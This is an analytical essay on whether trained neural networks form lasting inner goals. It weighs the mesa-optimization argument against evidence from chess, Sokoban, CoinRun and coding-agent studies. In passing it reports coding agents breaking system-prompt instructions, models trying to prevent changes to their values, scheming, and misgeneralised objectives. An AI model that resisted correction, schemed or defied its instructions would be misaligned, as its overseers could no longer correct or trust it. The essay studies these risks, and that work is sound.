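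The opposing view is that training on long tasks could produce lasting internal goals. Over hundreds of steps, an agent meets misleading messages, loses parts of its context and has to choose among actions its instructions don't cover. If training rewards only finished jobs, it favours networks that keep working towards the right result despite these problems, and a lasting goal would help them do so. That goal might be to finish the task, or to pass whatever check decides the reward. The newer models' resistance to drift could be an early result of such training, but it could equally come from reading the system prompt more reliably.

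The two views differ most clearly when a written instruction conflicts with something training has favoured. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) set up such conflicts in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*. They gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row and a standing instruction that favoured one value over another, such as efficiency over security. The code contained comments in favour of the other value. In a second set of runs, the researchers swapped the two values.

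When the system prompt told GPT-5 mini to save time by skipping a security check, the model broke the instruction more often as comments in favour of security accumulated, and by the ninth task it did so in every run. When the prompt told it to perform the check, it mostly obeyed, despite comments in favour of speed. A model that simply followed the system prompt or the latest comments should have treated the two instructions alike, so the weights must contain something that favours security.

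The strength and direction of these preferences vary between models. Grok Code Fast 1 was more likely to drop privacy protections when comments argued that complete data would be more useful. The comparison also isn't perfectly balanced, because a warning about legal penalties may be more persuasive than a complaint about slow code, even to a reader with no prior preference.

Arike and colleagues studied only goals given in prompts, but they point to another sign of lasting goals. Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without any prompt telling them to. This behavior is harder to explain as following a written goal.

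Neither result shows that the weights contain a description of a desired outcome. GPT-5 mini might have a stored goal of keeping systems secure, or only separate habits, such as checking logins and keeping passwords out of code. A security problem unlike any in its training could help distinguish the two, because habits alone wouldn't be enough to solve it.

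## The mesa-optimization argument tested against the cases

GPT-5 mini's preference for secure code could come from a stored goal or from a collection of habits, and no experiment has shown which. The mesa-optimization argument gives reasons to expect stored goals, at least in systems trained on varied tasks. Hubinger and colleagues published it in 2019, before anyone had found look-ahead in a chess network or routes in the Sokoban agent, so those discoveries are a fair test of it.

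### The argument

The argument has four premises:

- Varied tasks favour search over stored responses.
- Search is a compact program.
- Training favours compact programs.
- An inner objective only has to match the base objective on the training data.

The premises about variety and compactness suggest that training will sometimes produce a mesa-optimizer. The premise about training data suggests that the mesa-optimizer's objective may not be the one its designers wanted.

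A few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a network that learns the game has no use for search. When nearly every situation is new, stored responses run out, but a system that searches can still work out what to do. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Training has a fixed amount of optimization to spend, P, measured in bits, where one bit halves the number of remaining options. The task has N situations, each needing a completely different policy. It costs f(x) to build a system that can do x bits of optimization for itself, and training divides whatever is left among the N situations. The best x is the one that maximizes

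(P − f(x)) / N + x

The paper gives no figures, but suppose P is 10,000 and f(x) is x².

| Situations (N) | Best x | Bits of tuning per situation | Share of the work done at run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 997.5 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 75 | 40% |
| 200 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

The argument's weak point is its assumption that no two situations share a policy. When Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted this part of the paper online as *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, a reader pointed out that the language model GPT-2 did well at many tasks with a single way of predicting text. If one policy covers a thousand situations, training can tune it for all of them at once.

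Hubinger and colleagues illustrate compactness with a maze. A description of one route through a long maze has to list every turn, whereas a program that finds a route through any maze can be short. If training favours short programs strongly enough, it might produce a general maze-solver even from a single maze. They give several reasons why training would favour short programs. Designers often penalize large weights or make parts of a network share weights, a network of limited size has less room for long programs, and networks tend to fit simple patterns even without such pressure.

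"Risks from Learned Optimization" illustrates how an inner objective can go wrong with an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent whose objective is to reach red things would score just as well. The difference would appear only in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red.

The wrong objective may even have an advantage, because pursuing it can take less calculation. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, but people care about food, company and avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing its toe might slightly lower its chances of reproducing twenty years later.

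Hubinger and colleagues also give considerations on the other side:

- Developers often spend far more computing power on training a network than on running it, which favours doing the work in advance and storing the results as heuristics.
- Training usually proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach a search procedure that is useless until most of it is in place.
- A penalty on running time favours stored rules.
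- If programmers build in a search procedure, as they did in AlphaZero, the network has less need to learn one.

### Could heuristics be enough?

In the discussion of *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, one reader expected that a large enough network could play chess well using only learned heuristics. Another replied with a game designed to make heuristics useless. In its one-player version, the player adds A or B to a string on each turn. The game then scrambles the string with SHA-256, a standard function whose output looks random. After ten turns, the player wins if the first bit of the result is 1.

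About half of the 1,024 possible sequences win, but a player can't tell by looking at a string what it will turn into. A player relying only on habit would win about half the time. A program that could work through ten sequences in advance would find a winning one about 99.9 percent of the time.

Few real tasks are like this. The first reader also objected that search generalizes well only if the system knows its options, predicts their results accurately and rates those results correctly. AlphaZero could rely on the rules of chess. Dennett's robot R1 also searched for a plan, but it failed to predict that the bomb would come along on the wagon. A more varied world therefore makes search more useful but also makes the necessary predictions harder.

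### Is the definition too narrow?

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their main example of mesa-optimizers, but humans may not fit the definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. Most people couldn't say what their overall objective is, and it seems to change. Someone who wanted a family, for example, may decide that a life of public service would be more fulfilling. The reader who defended heuristics suspected that capable AI systems, too, would have no clear division between an objective and the abilities used to pursue it.

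One reply is to drop the requirement and count any system that plans flexibly. Humans would then qualify, but the argument's predictions would be weaker. If a system scores every plan against one objective, anyone who knows that objective has a good idea of what the system will do in a new situation. Without such an objective, knowing that the system plans is much less useful for predicting its behavior. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assumed search would produce coherent objectives, and that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

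*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, makes the opposite complaint. Read literally, the definition might cover every attention layer, since attention selects the useful ones from many inputs. The essay treats mesa-optimization as a matter of degree and compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search but relies on instincts shaped by years of searching.

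The essay predicts that networks will mostly use a messy stack of heuristics with some search-like parts, because a network that runs through its layers once can't keep repeating the same step. This fits Leela's network, which uses different attention heads in different kinds of position. The essay adds that its reasoning would need rethinking for networks that reuse their layers. The Sokoban agent does this before every move, and its planning is much more orderly.

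### Goal slots, a hospital and a frog

Belrose and Pope (2024) make the most direct attack on stored goals in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They mainly target the fear of scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training only so that it can pursue some other goal later. They reject what they call goal realism, the view that a system has a goal inside it that explains its behaviour. They prefer goal reductionism, the view that a system learns many heuristics for different situations, and that observers may use goals to summarize what it does.

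They also argue, quoting the researcher Beren Millidge, that a separate "goal slot" would be inefficient. A system that could serve any goal would have to keep information its present goal doesn't need and give up shortcuts that work for only one task. This argument is convincing for a system with a single job, like the charging robot, but much less so for one with thousands of jobs, where a replaceable goal saves work.

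Belrose and Pope then argue that even a system with an inner objective might not pursue it. In their example, a hospital uses a system that has an explicit objective and searches over plans. A language model proposes N plans for an operation, a classifier estimates each plan's chance of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate.

Suppose N is 3 and the plans for a hip replacement score 4, 2 and 3 percent. The system picks the one that scores 2 percent, which is still an ordinary plan because the language model proposed only ordinary plans. Raising N changes this only slowly. If the model proposes a certain strange plan once in a million attempts, the chance of the system picking it from 100 proposals is at most 1 in 10,000, however well it scores.

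With an enormous N, the system would find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as having the staff clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason why a classifier that learned from past medical plans would give blackmail an especially good score, so they don't expect the system to blackmail the managers into cancelling all surgery.

The hospital example shows that an inner score may explain only a small part of what a system does. Similarly, in Leela's network, look-ahead found winning sacrifices, but a bias towards safe moves overrode them. But the hospital's language model never uses the objective when it proposes plans. STRIPS used its goal to decide which actions to consider, so it could find plans that unguided proposals would almost never include. The Sokoban agent also draws routes backward from the targets. The hospital example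 therefore applies less to a system the more its goal guides its proposals.

Belrose and Pope also compare goal realism to Fodor's argument about a frog. The frog snaps at flies, but the small black dots around it are usually flies, so snapping at black dots would feed it equally well. Fodor argued that natural selection could not favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at dots, and he treated this as an objection to the theory of natural selection. The philosopher Alex Rosenberg replied that no frog has an inner goal that precise. Belrose and Pope conclude that training, like evolution, only has to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

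A frog that snaps at any dot can feed itself at its pond, but it will go hungry if somebody flicks black pellets past it, whether or not its goal ever had precise content. The CoinRun agent was in this position when the researchers moved the coin. Even if goal reductionism is right, a system may still behave badly in new conditions, but investigators may find no stored description of a goal behind the behaviour.

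### Clean and messy goals

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a range of possibilities between these views. In a clean system, the goal is in one place, and the rest of the system can serve whatever goal is put there. STRIPS is about as clean as a system can be. In a messy system, goals, beliefs and skills are tangled together in heuristics and impulses.

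Carlsmith places humans somewhere between explicit reasoning and heuristics. People can reason about how to do an unfamiliar task, but they also reach into a cookie jar without thinking as they walk past. He thinks that varied environments favour explicit reasoning, while the need to act quickly in a narrow range of situations favours heuristics. A bond trader with good instincts may do better than one who reasons about every trade, but those instincts could fail in the cryptocurrency market.

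A messy system may not apply its full abilities to a new goal. Carlsmith imagines two equally capable people applying for a job on a factory farm. Fred loves the work, while Bob cares deeply about animals and wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Bob would probably do the job worse even if he tried his best, because his compassion affects how he handles the animals as well as what he wants.

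Replying to Belrose and Pope's essay, Carlsmith objected that explicit goals do explain some human behaviour. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there, and he represents both that goal and how the ticket serves it. He agreed that if AI systems had goals only in a much thinner sense, scheming would be a far stranger hypothesis. One of the essay's authors said in the same discussion that they hadn't meant to deny that some AI systems would be well described as having goals.

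That leaves less disagreement than the names "realism" and "reductionism" suggest. The replacement test roughly measures where a system lies between clean and messy.

### Learning within a prompt

Some researchers use "mesa-optimization" to mean that a network learns from the examples in its prompt by solving a small optimization problem. Suppose the prompt contains the pairs 1 → 2, 2 → 4 and 3 → 6, followed by 5. The network could fit a rule to the pairs and answer 10.

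Von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *MesaNet*, built language models whose layers do this explicitly. For single numbers, a simplified version of such a layer finds the multiplier m that minimizes

½ Σ (v − m × k)² + ½ × λ × m²

where k is the first number in each pair, v is the second, and λ penalizes large multipliers. The answer is

m = Σ (k × v) / (Σ k² + λ)

For the three pairs, with λ = 0, this gives 28 / 14 = 2. The real layers use long lists of numbers in place of k and v and can give older text less weight.

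A MesaNet layer has an explicit objective and finds the values that score best on it, so it nearly meets the literal wording of the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer. But people wrote both the objective and the solver, so MesaNet is no evidence that training produces either. Earlier papers argued that ordinary transformers learn to do something similar on their own, though researchers disagree about how conclusive those results are.

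Even if transformers do learn this, the objective is only to fit the text already in the prompt. It doesn't describe an outcome in the world, and the network doesn't compare actions by whether they would bring one about. A forecaster who fits a curve to last week's temperatures also minimizes an error, but isn't trying to change the weather. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise don't count this kind of learning as agent behaviour.

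### The premises and the evidence

The cases somewhat support the premise about variety. Leela's network and the Sokoban agent constantly meet new positions, and both learned to look ahead. The largest language models sometimes prepare a word in advance. But CoinRun's levels also varied, and its agent did well by running to the right, while the Craftax agent managed with reflexes. Variety seems to favour search only when the right action depends on details that a simple rule can't capture. None of these studies compared otherwise similar networks trained on more and less varied tasks, which would be the proper test.

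The Sokoban agent is good evidence that search-like planning can be compact, because it draws routes with the same kernels on every square. Leela's network is less compact because its heads are more specialized. However, a preference for short programs favours general procedures, and many of those don't involve search. Blockhead, for example, could copy any stack of blocks with a small circuit and no search.

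The mouse that Elliott and colleagues trained learned simpler policies first, which fits the claim that training favours compact programs, but its simple policy was to head for a corner. Training can reach planning by degrees in language models, since middle-sized Qwen3 models had part of the mechanism for choosing "an" before "accountant". The network's design also matters, because a recurrent network without a grid layout did much worse at Sokoban.

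The Sokoban agent's training history also fits the idea that stored rules can replace some planning. In the 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, most of the benefit from extra thinking time appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. The benefit later shrank slowly on medium-difficulty levels but not on hard ones. The researchers speculate that the network had learned better heuristics for when to stop and think.

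The premise about training data has the strongest support, as long as "objective" can mean any tendency that a system acts on competently. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, the maze agents tended to head for the corner, and the Sokoban agent chose between routes without regard to the penalty for each step. But nobody found a stored objective in these agents that differed from the reward.

Hubinger and colleagues go further, arguing that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have the wrong objective, because many more wrong objectives than right ones fit the data. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning could be applied to addition. There are 100 million pairs of four-digit numbers, counting those with leading zeros, and in one experiment a network trained on 992 of them. Nearly every function that fits those 992 examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, yet such networks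 generalize to new sums.

So counting the possible inner objectives predicts little unless we know which ones training favours. CoinRun supports this, since moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. This weakens the claim that most inner objectives will be wrong, but it doesn't show that wrong ones will be rare. Some of the maze games that Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied needed a larger share of altered levels.

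### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer?

In 2025 Taufeeque and colleagues wrote that their work showed that agentic mesa-optimizers exist. In *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, slides for a 2026 talk, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues again call the agent a mesa-optimizer but say it has only "sort of a value function".

An appendix to the 2025 paper lists four parts that a search algorithm needs. The agent has a counterpart for each.

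| Part of a search algorithm | Counterpart in the agent |
|---|---|
| A representation of situations | Channels that mark objects and planned movements |
| A model of what actions do | Kernels that extend a route by one square, and negative values at walls |
| A way to decide what to explore next | Routes that grow from boxes and targets together, straight ahead where possible |
| A value for choosing the final plan | The strength of each route's activations |

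The dispute is about the value. Taufeeque and colleagues compare a route's strength, which targets raise and obstacles lower, to an estimate of how good each move is. They also suspect the network estimates its future reward by counting the squares its routes cover. If so, the network has information about the length of its plans but doesn't use it to choose between routes.

The agent is probably not a mesa-optimizer under the strict definition, which requires an explicit objective for scoring the options. A route's strength is a by-product of drawing the route, and mostly reflects how early and how firmly its two ends connected. The rule that boxes belong on targets is a compiled goal, and the researchers haven't found a separate description of a good result.

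Bush and colleagues use a looser standard, counting an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The Sokoban agent does all of this. For instance, it drops a route that runs into a wall and follows a replacement. If a mesa-optimizer is any trained system that compares plans by some learned standard, then the agent's investigators are right that it is one.

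The choice of definition affects what people can predict. In one of the researchers' tests, the agent took the longer of two routes to a target. Somebody who believed it scored its routes by the reward would have expected it to take the shorter one.

### Do the planners' failures count against learned goals?

The decline of symbolic planners is evidence against learned goals only if it was more likely to happen in a world where trained networks don't form them. The rule for updating the odds that networks form goals is

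new odds = old odds × (chance of the decline if networks form goals) / (chance of the decline if they don't)

Handwritten descriptions of the world would have been laborious and incomplete whether or not networks form goals. Suppose the decline of symbolic planners had an 80 percent chance of happening if networks form goals and a 90 percent chance if they don't. Someone who initially gave a 50 percent chance that networks form goals should then lower it only to about 47 percent.

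Those figures are guesses, but the answer would be very different only if stored goals had held the planners back, and there is little sign that they did. The goal was usually one of the shortest formulas in the program, planners kept getting better at planning for new goals, and "The Bitter Lesson" recommends search as well as learning.

Networks usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights that improve the score. This process avoids some of the difficulties programmers faced in building symbolic planners, but it has others of its own.

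| Cost | For programmers | For gradient descent |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the world | People write every formula and operator | The network learns from data |
| Storing a goal | One formula | Several parts of the network must learn to use it, which pays off mainly if goals vary |
| Searching at run time | Grows quickly with the size of the problem | Also grows quickly, and a single run has a fixed number of layers |
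| Building the first working version | People can build the parts separately and join them later | Each small change usually has to help by itself |

Symbolic planners probably declined mainly because people had to describe the world for them. Gradient descent doesn't need people to do this, so the decline gives little reason to doubt that trained networks will form goals. But gradient descent can't plan ahead as programmers can, so it may miss a design whose parts are useful only in combination. Fikes and Nilsson, for example, could write a theorem prover and a list of operators knowing that neither would fetch a box without the other.

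As Bylander's results imply, the computational difficulty of searching at run time is the only part of the planners' record that also applies to networks. A network that must answer in a single run has little room for search, so it may perform better if training fills it with heuristics instead.

Language models that reason at length before they act have more room for mesa-optimization, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to be more likely in systems that can save intermediate results. But when a model saves those results as text, it can keep its goal in the text too, as agents do when they reread the user's request.

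The planners' successes show that a stored goal is very useful when combined with a good world model and a search procedure. But people deliberately combined those parts in every planner, so the planners' record can't show how often training would produce the same design.
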